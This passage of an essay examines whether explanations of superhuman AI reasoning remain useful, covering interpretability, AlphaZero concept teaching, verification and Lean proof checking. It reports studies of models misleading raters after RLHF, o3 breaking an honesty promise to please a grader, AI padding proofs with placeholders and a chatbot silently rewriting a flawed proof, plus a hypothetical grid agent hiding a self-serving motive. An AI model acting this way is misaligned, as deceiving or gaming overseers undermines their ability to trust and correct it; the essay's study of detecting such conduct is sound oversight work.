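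They argue that because a network can correctly answer questions it has never seen, it must have picked up regularities in its training data, not just memorised a list of answers. A regularity can be described more briefly than a full list of cases, as an equation for a pendulum is shorter than a table of its positions. On this view, the network already contains an explanation of its own behaviour, and the researcher's job is to extract it.

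This gives them a strict test of whether an explanation is faithful. The explanation's intermediate steps must match the network's activations, layer by layer, and its results must match the network's outputs. The school method and the two parallel calculations both give 95 for 36 + 59, but only the parallel calculations could pass this test.

The argument makes it likely that there is something to extract, but it doesn't show that people could understand it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves point out that a zip file is shorter than the original but no easier to understand. Similarly, a network might have learned a compact rule whose terms mean nothing to anyone.

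*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, an earlier study of the same program, offers some evidence for optimism. It found that many human chess concepts could be read accurately from AlphaZero's network, even though the program never saw a human game. Other systems may therefore arrive at our concepts too. But the researchers could test only for concepts they already had, so the result does not show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge lies outside them.

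Interpretability can also be useful if the principle is true of only some things in a network. People understand the idea of favouring oneself very well, so the engineers could look for it even if they could not understand the rest of the plan.

### Alien concepts

An alien concept is a distinction that a model uses and that nobody can put into human concepts, so people could not learn it even from a good teacher. This is a stronger condition than being new to people. Prime numbers were once new, but a teacher could have explained them in a few minutes.

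Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, call such distinctions xeno-representations and ask how researchers might look for them. They distinguish identifying a representation from interpreting it, although the two usually happen together. Researchers identify a representation when they can locate it, detect it reliably and change it with predictable effects. They interpret it when they can say what it stands for. Researchers can do both with a feature for refusing requests, but they could only identify an alien concept.

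Biologists have found regular structure in sperm whales' calls, including rhythm and ornamentation, without knowing what much of it is for. Similarly, the engineers might discover that a certain direction in the grid agent's activations is strong whenever the agent postpones a new line, and that weakening it makes the agent build the line at once. They could then monitor the direction and set off an alarm when it strengthened. They would have some control over the agent but still could not explain the delay to anyone else.

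Pierucci and colleagues suggest looking for internal patterns that recur across many inputs, change the model's behaviour when researchers alter them, and are hard to label consistently. These criteria would produce interesting candidates, but they could not prove that any of them was alien. A pattern might be hard to label because it mixes several ordinary concepts, or because nobody has thought of the right label yet.

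They also think that existing research gives a misleading impression of how familiar the concepts inside models are. Most methods start from a human concept, such as truthfulness or sentiment, and search the network for it. Researchers tend to judge even the other methods successful when people can label the results, so it is unsurprising that they keep finding concepts they recognise. This is a fair criticism of the evidence, but it does not show that models also contain unfamiliar concepts.

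Pierucci and colleagues use a counting argument to show that there is room for alien concepts. They treat any set of possible activations as a property of the network, which has that property when its activation is in the set. If there are infinitely many possible activations, then by Cantor's theorem the sets of activations form a larger infinity than the whole numbers. Descriptions are finite strings of symbols, so they can all be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. There are therefore more properties than descriptions, and some properties have no description.

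Real computers store numbers with limited precision, so the number of possible activations N is finite, and there are 2ᴺ properties. Every property can therefore be described, if only by listing the activations that have it, but most need a very long description. An activation of just 40 numbers, each either 0 or 1, would have about a trillion possible values, and describing a typical property would take about a trillion bits. Reading those bits at the speed Suzuki and Wang assumed would take about 275 years.

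The mathematics is correct, but almost all of these properties are arbitrary collections of activations with nothing in common. Pierucci and colleagues accept this, and they call something a representation only if it tracks a regularity and the model uses it. They say only experiments can show whether a model has representations that people cannot interpret.

The argument is even further from its intended use than that, because any distinction a network makes has a finite description, consisting of the network's weights and a rule for reading off the result. So no real network could compute any of the indescribable properties in the infinite version. A model's concepts might still be beyond people because people cannot make sense of a description, even one short enough to read, but counting cannot show whether that happens.

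### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

The AlphaZero study looked for concepts that a machine has and people lack, and then tried to teach them to people. The published paper calls this target M − H, where M is the machine's knowledge and H is human knowledge. Unlike most earlier work, the study did not start from a list of human concepts.

AlphaZero chooses a move by combining its neural network with a search through possible continuations. The search produces a line of play that the program prefers and other lines that it rejects. Schut and colleagues ran the positions from both through the network and recorded the activations. They then looked for a list of weights v that satisfied

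v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

Here z⁺ₜ is the activation after t moves of the preferred line, z⁻ₜ is the activation after t moves of a rejected one, and the dot stands for a weighted sum. The direction v is at least as strong in the plan AlphaZero chose as in the plans it rejected. For plans meant to prevent something, the inequality is reversed. Many lists of weights could satisfy these conditions, so the software chose the one with the smallest total size, ignoring signs. This leaves most weights at zero and keeps the concept simple.

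The researchers decided where in the network to search by comparing AlphaZero's games with grandmasters' games, using 17,184 positions. In two late layers, activations from AlphaZero's games varied in more independent directions than those from human games, so those layers seemed the most likely places to find something new.

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), the longer preprint of the study, describes two filters for the directions the researchers found. The first tested whether the concept behind a direction could be taught. The researchers collected positions that strongly showed the concept and used them to train a second AI that had not yet learned it. They dropped the concept if the second AI did not get better at finding AlphaZero's moves in similar positions, which removed 97.6% of the candidates.

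The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers checked whether they could rebuild the concept's direction more accurately from activations in AlphaZero's games than from activations in human games. If they could not, human players probably already had the idea. This filter removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. About 17 of every 1,000 original candidates would pass both filters.

The researchers then turned the surviving concepts into chess puzzles. Each grandmaster worked through 36 to 48 puzzles in three phases, first trying to solve puzzles unaided, then studying puzzles together with AlphaZero's solutions, and finally trying new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers didn't define the concepts for the players, partly because they found them hard to name without oversimplifying. Their best label for the idea behind the queen's retreat to c1 was roughly "dynamic piece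 maneuvers that span the chess board".

| Player | Share solved before studying | Share solved afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Grandmaster 1 | 0% | 42% |
| Grandmaster 2 | 33% | 58% |
| Grandmaster 3 | 25% | 42% |
| Grandmaster 4 | 38% | 44% |

Together, the four players improved from 13 to 24 correct answers out of 52. Their comments also suggested that they understood and appreciated AlphaZero's plans.

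With only four grandmasters, all of them would improve one time in sixteen even if teaching had no effect and each was equally likely to get better or worse. The fourth grandmaster's gain was a single puzzle. The study also had no comparison group of grandmasters who practised without seeing AlphaZero's solutions, so some of the improvement may have come from practice, or from learning that the natural move in these puzzles was usually wrong. The study counted an answer as correct if it agreed with AlphaZero's, and did not measure whether the players won more games afterwards.

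Even so, the study shows that researchers can extract an idea from a superhuman system without knowing in advance what it is, and it gives some evidence that experts can learn the idea from examples. If the experts did learn these ideas, then the ideas were not beyond human understanding. Schut and colleagues suspect that AlphaZero plays differently mainly because it lacks human players' habits about which ideas belong in which positions, so it uses familiar ideas in unexpected places.

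AlphaZero may still have alien concepts, because the study kept only concepts that another AI could learn. Most of the rejected directions were probably noise, since even another network could learn nothing from them. The best candidates would be concepts that an AI student learns easily but a grandmaster never learns. The preprint gives an example of a concept that was learned and an example of one that was not, but after only a few puzzles, a failure may just mean that the player needed more time.

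A chess player can watch a whole plan unfold in a dozen moves and compare it with thousands of remembered games, but the grid's engineers would have to learn from a plan that takes fifteen years, without many similar grids to practise on.

### Inspecting a model or learning from it

AlphaZero could not discuss its moves, so the researchers had to extract the concepts and write the lessons themselves. A language model could do some of the teaching. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, distinguish two approaches. In inspective interpretability, researchers examine the model's internals, such as its features and circuits. In agentic interpretability, the model helps a person understand it through conversation and adapts its explanations to what the person seems to know.

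Kim, who also worked on the AlphaZero study, and her colleagues imagine a chess program that can talk. It might detect that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slow manoeuvres, then choose puzzles just beyond the player's ability. It could give a new concept a made-up name, such as "super_chess_37", and answer questions about it. The approach draws on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea that people learn best from tasks they cannot yet do alone but can do with help.

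Conversation with the model could make explanations of superhuman reasoning easier to understand than a fixed report would, because a confused reader can ask again. But it would be hard to measure how well this works, because two people would have different conversations with the same model, and one might learn more because she asked better questions. Some tests could replace the human learners with other language models, but that would not show what people had understood. If the knowledge is superhuman, people may also be unable to check directly whether the lesson was correct. In chess, the researchers could at least count how often the players found AlphaZero's move.

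Kim and colleagues concede that the approach depends on a cooperative model. If a model deliberately deceives people, a conversation with it may leave out the behaviour that matters most. They recommend inspective methods for high-stakes safety work, so teaching people a model's ideas and checking the model are separate aims. An agent that wanted to protect its data centres' electricity supply could teach people the rest of the plan very well while hiding that motive.

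They suggest one way to combine the approaches, which they call "open-model surgery". Researchers would question a model while changing its internal activity, much as surgeons talk to an awake patient during a brain operation. The grid's engineers might ask why a new line should run through a certain valley, and the agent might answer that the route avoids winter storms. They could then suppress the feature for its data centres and have it plan the route again. If the line moved to another valley while the storm forecasts stayed the same, the agent's answer would have been incomplete. The test would work only if the engineers had found the right feature and the agent had no other way to represent its data centres.

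## What explanation is for, and whether that survives when nobody can check it

The engineers who ask the grid agent why a line should cross a certain valley want to catch a hidden motive. CK, the phone customer, wanted to overturn a refusal. The four grandmasters studied AlphaZero's moves to improve their own play. No single explanation would serve all three purposes, so whether explanation is still useful when a system reasons better than its readers depends on which purpose it is meant to serve.

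### Five uses for an explanation

*Machine Reasoning Explainability* (Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues, 2020) starts from a question the recipient should ask: "What will I do with the explanation?" Laws and research on AI suggest five main answers.

A person may want to contest a decision, as CK did, by finding a wrong entry or an unfair reason. Someone given an answer may want to judge whether to accept it. Those who oversee a system look for faults and hidden aims. Students and researchers hope to learn something they can use themselves. An authority or company with power over people owes them reasons for how it uses that power, even if nobody plans to appeal.

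| Purpose | Post-hoc explanation | Chain of thought | Interpretability | Must the reader judge that the answer is right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contesting a decision | Good, if faithful: a counterfactual shows which data mattered | Limited: the text may omit what decided the case | Limited so far: descriptions often get details wrong | No, a wrong entry or an unfair reason is enough |
| Judging whether to accept an answer | Good only if it makes the answer easier to check | Good only if the reader can check the steps | Weak: it shows how the network computed the answer, not that the answer is right | Yes |
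| Detecting faults or hidden aims | Sometimes: LIME exposed the reliance on message headers | Often, while the model still writes its reasons down | Good for finding leads, which need confirming | No |
| Learning | Limited | Good, if legible | Possible, as with the grandmasters | Someone must, or the lesson may be false |
| Justifying power over people | Partial | Partial | Weak: few people can follow it | Partly: people must be able to tell good reasons from bad |

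### One goal or several

Páez (2019) argues in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that these purposes share one goal, human understanding. He draws on philosophers who hold that people can understand something through an account that is partly false. Physics students, for example, learn how objects fall from a model that ignores air resistance. Páez thinks an approximate model of a neural network can also give people real understanding. How good the approximation is depends on the audience, since a doctor or parole officer who uses a system will not become a computer scientist.

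He also separates understanding from trust. Trusting an output means deciding to act on it, and two people who understand a system equally well may decide differently because one has more to lose.

Buchholz (2022), in *A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, treats explanations as means to an end and holds that people should use a method only if it furthers their end. To describe that end, they must say what needs explaining, to whom and why. LIME helps a system's users understand its predictions for one kind of case, while counterfactuals help the people a decision affects. Buchholz concludes that the methods differ because they serve different ends, and that they share only this means-end structure.

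Páez would accept much of this, because he does not expect one method to work for everyone either. But he also tolerates partly false accounts, which suit some purposes far better than others. A simplified account of the grid plan could teach the engineers a lot about power grids and still leave out the agent's data centres, the only part that matters to someone looking for a hidden aim.

Human understanding can mean understanding why an answer is right or why a system gave it, and these are separate goals. A law that requires "an explanation" without saying what the explanation is for leaves unclear what would satisfy the requirement. Explanation could also become useless for one purpose and remain useful for another.

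### The argument that explanation becomes useless

The case against explaining superhuman reasoning is short:

1. An explanation is useful only so far as it lets its recipient verify the answer.
2. Nobody can verify the answers that superhuman reasoning produces.
3. So explaining those answers is useless.

The best support for the first step comes from *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023), which examines why explanations so rarely improve people's decisions. It concludes that an explanation helps someone decide whether to accept an AI's recommendation only if it makes the recommendation easier to verify.

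Fok and Weld's main example is a maze. An AI system reports that a path leads from the entrance to the exit. Without an explanation, a person must either trust the system or solve the maze. If the system draws the path, she can trace it and see whether it crosses a wall. Fok and Weld compare this to NP-complete problems, a large family in which finding a solution seems to be much harder than checking one.

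Even an inaccurate AI can be useful if people can verify its answers. Fok and Weld imagine a person who classifies 80% of images correctly and an AI that classifies only 10% correctly. If the AI's explanations always let her tell whether it is right, she can accept its correct answers and classify the rest herself, getting 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82% right.

Fok and Weld also sorted 29 published results by whether the explanations allowed people to verify the AI's answer. In all five results where they did, people working with the AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. This happened in only three of the other 24 results, and in those three, people working with the AI also outperformed both when they saw only its answers and confidence scores. Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations allowed verification, so hindsight may have influenced the sorting.

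A newer experiment fits the theory less neatly. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered logic questions from the American law school admission test with help from a model that was right 60% of the time. Those who saw only the model's answers scored 48.5%. Those who also saw explanations from a language model scored 72.5%, well above the model, though they corrected only 47.5% of its mistakes. Bansal's experiment used questions from the same test, and Fok and Weld had judged that its explanations did not help people verify the answers. Perhaps the newer explanations set out the deductions well enough for people to check them, or explanations can help in some other way.

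If Fok and Weld are right, an explanation's faithfulness hardly matters for a single decision. People can check a proof without knowing how anyone found it, and a printout of a model's weights is faithful but doesn't help anyone check an answer.

### Why verification might fail

The case for the second step can start with another of Fok and Weld's mazes, which has three exits. The system recommends the nearest one, but drawing the path to it does not show that the other two are further away. Fok and Weld expect an explanation to help only if it shows the shortest path to each exit. Checking a claim that any plan is the best likewise requires comparing it with the alternatives, and the fifteen-year grid plan has more alternatives than anyone could examine.

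Readers also need enough knowledge to recognise a good answer. Fok and Weld take this condition from psychologists who studied how groups solve problems. In a group, a member with the right solution can convince the others only if they know enough to see that it is right. Students can often follow a proof they could not have found, but as the gap between system and reader grows, fewer readers will know enough to recognise a good answer.

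Some evidence suggests that explanations help less as answers become more complex. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) had people check an AI's answers using either a full document, the relevant passages, or an AI-written explanation. People with the passages or the explanation checked faster than those with the full document and were no less accurate overall. They were less accurate on answers that combined many facts, such as lists and summaries, though that difference may be due to chance. People with the explanation also relied more on the AI for those answers.

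The second step is too broad, since software has checked the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. But it seems true of the grid plan as a whole. Fok and Weld ask whether a system that outperforms people should act alone, because someone persuaded by explanations to trust it blindly is not really overseeing it.

However, Fok and Weld apply their theory only to people who accept or reject individual recommendations. They name debugging, audits, legal compliance and learning as other uses of explanation, so the theory alone cannot show that explanation is useless.

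### What an explanation is worth to a reader who cannot verify it

A reader who cannot verify an answer may still learn something from an explanation about how likely the answer is to be right. So even for deciding whether to accept an answer, being unable to verify it doesn't necessarily make the explanation useless.

Suppose the grid's engineers consider the agent's proposals one at a time, and each is right with probability 0.9. Accepting a right proposal gains 1, in millions of euros, and accepting a wrong one loses 20. Rejecting a proposal gains and loses nothing. If the engineers accept everything, their average result per proposal is

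0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1

Without further information, they should therefore reject everything and get 0, even though nine proposals in ten are right.

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) measures the value of information as the difference between the best expected result a person could get from a decision with the information and the best without it. Here, the best expected result without it is 0. The table shows what happens if the engineers accept a proposal whenever its explanation seems sound.

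| Right proposals whose explanation seems sound | Wrong proposals whose explanation seems sound | Average result of following the explanations | Value of the explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2% | 0.72 − 0.04 = 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 80% | 40% | 0.72 − 0.80 = −0.08 | 0 |
| 95% | 95% | 0.855 − 1.90 = −1.045 | 0 |

The value in the last two rows is 0 because engineers who knew these rates would ignore the explanations and reject everything. If the explanations persuaded them and they followed them, they would do worse than if they had never read them. In the last row they would lose 1.045 per proposal on average, nearly as much as if they had accepted everything.

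More generally, let p be the probability that an answer is right, G the gain from accepting a right answer and L the loss from accepting a wrong one. Let a be the share of right answers whose explanation seems sound, and b the same share for wrong answers. Following the explanations beats rejecting everything when

p × a × G > (1 − p) × b × L

which is the same as

a / b > (1 − p)L / (pG)

With the engineers' numbers, the right-hand side is (0.1 × 20) / (0.9 × 1), or about 2.2. Explanations must therefore seem sound at least 2.2 times as often for right proposals as for wrong ones. The ratio is 40 in the first row, 2 in the second and 1 in the third.

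The formula does not require the engineers to follow the agent's reasoning. If wrong proposals tended to come with muddled or contradictory explanations, the ratio could exceed 2.2 even though nobody could verify any proposal. Fok and Weld allow for this by describing verification as a matter of degree.

Guo and colleagues also prove that an explanation calculated only from a system's input and output adds nothing for an ideal reasoner who already has both. Explanations help people because people cannot work out everything the data imply. In principle, then, a reader far less capable than the system could gain a lot, but only if she can tell good explanations from bad ones.

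### How well people tell them apart

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested people who mostly could not verify the answers they were shown. The participants were high-school graduates given science and maths problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering institutes. Each participant saw eight answers from the model DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for each one they judged correctly. The researchers assigned 25 people to each kind of explanation.

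| What participants saw with the question | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 1.1 |
| A summary of the chain of thought | 66.0% | 51.0% | 1.3 |
| An argument for the answer, written afterwards | 74.0% | 58.0% | 1.3 |
| The full chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% | 1.4 |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 1.4 |

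Every ratio is well below 2.2, so none of these explanations would be worth following in the engineers' situation. Showing both sides worked best, because it was the only format that clearly raised acceptance of right answers while bringing acceptance of wrong ones below half. But each row rests on only about 100 right and 100 wrong answers, so some of the differences between formats may be chance. Participants lost no more by accepting a wrong answer than by rejecting a right one, and they might have been more careful if they had stood to lose twenty times as much from a mistake.

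At lower stakes, explanations this good would have some value. With p = 0.9 and a gain of 1, following the two-sided explanations is the best policy if the loss from a wrong answer is between about 5.5 and 13. It is better to accept every answer if the loss is smaller, and to reject every answer if it is larger.

Participants were poor judges of what helped them. They rated arguments for the AI's answer as helpful for understanding how the AI had reached it in 83% of cases, although a different model had written those arguments afterwards, so they could not have been a record of the process. They rated the full chain of thought as helpful in 56.5% of cases. When they did find a chain of thought helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers, although only half of all the answers were right.

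*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) similarly reports that explanations made people rely more on the AI's predictions but did not make their decisions more accurate on average. People who saw only the predictions already relied more on correct predictions than on incorrect ones.

A coherent explanation is also weak evidence that the model has identified why its answer works. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (Chacón Sartori, 2026), language models tried to improve a compiler, a program that turns code into instructions for a processor. They often succeeded but gave the wrong reason. When they tuned the settings for training another model, they more often diagnosed the problem correctly but failed to fix it. Their explanations were coherent in both tasks. These are only two tasks, but they show why a reader should not infer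 that an answer will work because its explanation is coherent, or that an explanation is true because the answer works.

### Training that makes wrong answers convincing

Training can change how often a system's wrong answers seem sound. Many developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, and developers train a second model to predict those ratings, then train the first to produce answers that the second rates highly. If the raters cannot tell right answers from wrong ones, this rewards the model for being convincing.

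*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reported an early test on two small models. One answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. Experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and students who knew the programming language had ten minutes to judge each program.

After the training, the judges approved more of the models' outputs, but the outputs were correct hardly more often. The share of wrong story answers the judges accepted rose from 41% to 65% with one way of scoring answers during training, and from 47% to 70% with another. The share of wrong programs they accepted rose from 30% to 48%. The trained story model made up more convincing evidence, including statistics, and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the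 few simple tests the judges ran.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious faults in this experiment (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*). During training, the software had cut the stories so short that the model could not have worked out the answer in more than 85% of cases. The model that scored its answers never saw the story, so it could reward arguments only for sounding good. When they corrected both faults and used a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the model no longer scored higher while becoming less accurate. They reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the tests with human judges. They still think that training on human approval can teach models to mislead people, but they consider Wen's figures much too high.

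The faults are instructive because a scorer who has never seen the story is in much the same position as a person rating a fifteen-year grid plan. But the model in Wen's experiment also lacked the story, whereas a superhuman agent would know far more than its raters. Chandna and colleagues corrected both faults together, so their results do not show what a model learns when it could give the right answer but its scorer cannot recognise one.

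Later work suggests that more accurate models do not automatically give explanations that expose their mistakes. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, measured how well an explanation helps a reader judge an answer. They split the answers into four groups, according to whether the answer was right and whether the reader had judged it correctly before seeing the explanation. The score is the average over the groups:

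v = ¼ (v₁ + v₂ + v₃ + v₄)

Each term is the share of answers in one group that the reader judges correctly when given the explanation. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time and a reader accepts every answer. She judges 90% of the answers correctly but scores only 0.5, because she misses every mistake.

Zhu and colleagues mostly used small language models as readers, after finding that their judgments agreed moderately well with those of 19 students. Training made the tested models far more accurate, by up to 56 percentage points on school arithmetic, but barely changed their scores on this measure. In one model, training on human preferences made mistakes harder to spot. Before this training, the model's explanations let readers catch 72% of the wrong arithmetic answers they would otherwise have missed. Afterwards, the figure was 60%. Across seven models, the more accurate ones tended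 to score lower, mainly because readers missed more of their wrong answers. This may be partly because a better model's remaining mistakes are subtler.

Adding information from outside the original explanation helped, but rewriting the explanation in a clearer or less confident style did not reliably help. For maths problems, Zhu and colleagues had a model compare the solution with other attempts and point out where they disagreed. For factual questions, they had a stronger model check each claim and mark the errors. Each method raised the scores by up to 0.09. The method for factual questions needs a more capable checker, which nobody would have for the best system in the world.

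### Finding out why without judging the answer

Explanations can help people learn about a system as well as verify its answers. A model can give the right answer for a bad reason, and people can sometimes discover that reason even when they cannot judge the answer.

During reinforcement learning, a grader scores the model's outputs. The grader is often a program, such as one that runs tests on code. The model may learn to do what its users or developers want, or it may learn to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, both kinds of model produce the same outputs, so nobody could tell them apart from their outputs alone.

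Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate the two. They took two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards a certain behaviour and developers who prefer the opposite. For the other copy, the researchers swapped the preferences. They then gave both copies the same tasks and calculated

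gap = R(grader wants it, developers do not) − R(developers want it, grader does not)

R is how often the model shows the behaviour. The gap is positive for a model that follows the grader, negative for one that follows its developers, and about zero for one that ignores both.

Many of the tests used behaviours with no right answer, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. The researchers only had to see whose preference the model followed, not judge which choice was better. To check the method, they applied it to models they had trained to please the grader, the users or the developers' leadership. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please.

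They then tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. In one task, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest but could complete its work only by breaking the promise. An earlier version broke it 40% of the time if the documents said the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% if they said the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training.

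This supports the causal explanation that the late version often broke its promise because it expected the grader to reward that. The explanation resembles the counterfactual a lender can give a rejected applicant, except that the researchers changed the model's beliefs instead of an applicant's income. It also does not depend on what the model writes about its own motives, which is an advantage because when the researchers stated the grader's preference in the prompt, some models recognised a test and chose the answer they thought would look good.

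The grid's engineers could adapt the method by training one copy of the agent to believe that its servers are in the north and another to believe that they are in the south, without changing how much electricity either site needs. An impartial agent should produce much the same plan in both cases. If the most secure lines moved with the agent's supposed location, the engineers would have strong evidence that it was favouring its own servers, even if they didn't know where the lines ought to go.

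Højmark and colleagues tested the method mainly on programming tasks, and a model may behave differently elsewhere. The invented documents may also have side effects. The late version of o3 broke its promise slightly less often than usual even when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, perhaps because so many documents about honesty had made honesty more prominent. And the engineers can test only for motives they have thought of.

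A defender of the argument could say that an explanation is useful only if it lets its recipient verify something she needs to know. That is more plausible, but it makes the next step much harder to defend. That step would now have to claim that nobody can verify anything important about a system whose answers they cannot check, and the servers test is designed to verify something important about such a system.

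Fok and Weld point out that a person who looks at a system's reasons and finds a bad one may reject an answer that happens to be right. The bad reason may not matter for a single decision, but it matters more when people will rely on the system for fifteen years, because its reasons help them predict what it will do in new situations. Højmark and colleagues warn that a model that has learned to satisfy a grader may stop doing what its developers want when no grader is present, or when the grader can no longer tell what is correct.

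### Contesting, learning and justifying power

An applicant could still contest a decision by a superhuman credit model. She might not know whether a strange pattern in her phone bills predicts a missed payment, but she could show that the bills belonged to someone else. A court could also rule that the lender may not use her ethnicity, however well it predicts missed payments. For either challenge, she would need a faithful account of which data affected the decision, but she would not have to reason better than the model.

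Learning depends more on being able to check the answer, or at least to test the lesson. Chess players can try a new idea in hundreds of games and see whether they win more often. The engineers could learn a rule about when to postpone a power line and follow it for years before discovering it was wrong. Until then, as Palod's participants showed, they might feel they understood it perfectly well.

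Justifying power is harder still. Suppose a government closes a power station because the agent's plan requires it, and the people who lose their jobs ask why. An official can read them the agent's explanation, but cannot defend it against their objections if nobody in the government can tell whether it is good.

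## Checking an answer without following the reasoning

The official who closes the power station cannot judge the agent's reasons, but she could still defend the closure if she had another way to confirm that the plan was right. For some problems, a person can check an answer without knowing how anyone reached it.

### When checking is easier than finding

Suppose someone wants to know whether 8,633 is a prime number. They could divide it by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on through the primes, and on the 24th division they would find that 89 goes into it exactly. Someone told that 8,633 is 89 × 97 can confirm with one multiplication that it is not prime. For much larger numbers, a computer can multiply two 300-digit primes in far less than a second, but recovering them from the product by trial division would take more steps than there are atoms in the observable universe. Mathematicians know better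 ways to factor, but the work still grows much faster than the work of checking.

The multiplication comes out the same whether the factors came from a genius, a superhuman machine or a lucky guess.

Some answers are harder to check. In a problem called 3-SAT, a planner has n yes-or-no choices and a list of conditions. Each condition requires at least one of three options, such as "close plant A, build line B, or leave out line C". The question is whether any set of choices meets every condition. If one does, the planner can show it, and anyone can check it against the list. If none does, no known method always gives a short proof, because the proof has to rule out all 2ⁿ combinations. A claim that the grid plan is the best available is hard to check for the same reason.

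The grid plan's results also come too late, and even after fifteen years they would be weak evidence. Suppose the agent predicts that winter blackouts will be very rare, but its plan leaves a one-in-ten chance of one each winter. The country would still have about a 21% chance (0.9¹⁵) of avoiding blackouts for all fifteen winters. An engineer could follow perhaps three such plans to completion in a career.

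### What a Lean check establishes

Mathematicians had trouble checking each other's work long before AI. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a "trust bottleneck" in mathematics, because no researcher can personally verify every result. It presents Lean as a remedy.

A Lean file contains definitions, the statement of a theorem, and a proof, which is an expression built from axioms, definitions and earlier theorems. Suppose one step uses the theorem that if a divides b and b divides c, then a divides c. The step must include proofs that a divides b and that b divides c. Lean's kernel confirms that each has exactly the required form, and it does the same for every step inside them, down to the axioms. This check requires no explanation of why anyone would take a particular step. In the talk *Lean*, de Moura (2026), the language's chief architect, notes that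 people can also export a proof and check it independently.

The kernel doesn't check whether the formal statement is the one people care about. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b, c and n are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematics blog, gives a two-line Lean version that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts this version as a meaningful statement, though it would reject any proof of it. A mistake that made the theorem easier to prove would be more dangerous, because Lean would then accept a proof of the wrong statement.

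Just reading the statement can take a lot of work. One Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needs over 10,000 lines of definitions on top of Mathlib, the library that human experts have checked. The company Axiom Math has used AI to produce a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The definitions that matter to its statement take up about 5,600 lines of code. The Xena post reports that its author has not met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the exceptional groups on the list. According to the post, the strongest evidence by far that the statement is right is that the code proves it. This evidence is reasonable but indirect, since it relies on the fact that a wrong entry in the list would probably make the theorem false and so impossible to prove.

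AI systems can also fill gaps in ways that satisfy the checker. *Automation Without Understanding* (Park, 2026) describes two attempts to put an AI-found disproof into the proof checker Lean. In one, the software covered missing number theory with placeholders that passed the checks but proved nothing. In the other, the team assumed the two deepest results without proof and said so in the theorem's statement. Only someone who knows the number theory can see how much either version leaves out.

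Someone must also run the check. When Anthropic produced 13 million lines of Lean for Fermat's Last Theorem, it asked the Xena post's author to look at them. His machine ran out of memory, and he declined to vouch for the code until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores. Hindustan Times reports that the non-profit that develops Lean ran the code for the Riemann hypothesis and announced "full confidence" in the proof the day after its release.

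### Hundreds of proofs at once

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three of them the next day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). One had a sign error that invalidated an argument, and the other two relied on a construction from that manuscript. OpenAI also revised fourteen others, repairing some proofs and correcting some claims, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

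About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, and none of the three withdrawn ones did. A tired reader can easily miss a wrong sign, but Lean's kernel would reject a proof that depended on it.

However, a manuscript that comes with Lean code may still have an unchecked main result. Xena counts 290 theorems with code and finds that in around 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. For a manuscript on Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem open since 1960, the code proves a corollary and not the conjecture itself. OpenAI published the code alongside the papers but did not claim that it proved every main theorem.

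Even when the code proves the main theorem, it may not support the paper's argument. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the paper with the Lean code for OpenAI's September result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In one lemma, the paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives, whereas the Lean version needs five. Elsewhere, the two reach different bounds by different arguments.

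Bastounis and colleagues, for example, gave a chatbot a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof wrongly factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0, the expression equals 1 but the product equals −1. When asked to write this argument in Lean, the chatbot corrected the factors without pointing out the change and returned a valid proof of the theorem. Anyone who took the successful check as approval of the original argument would have been mistaken.

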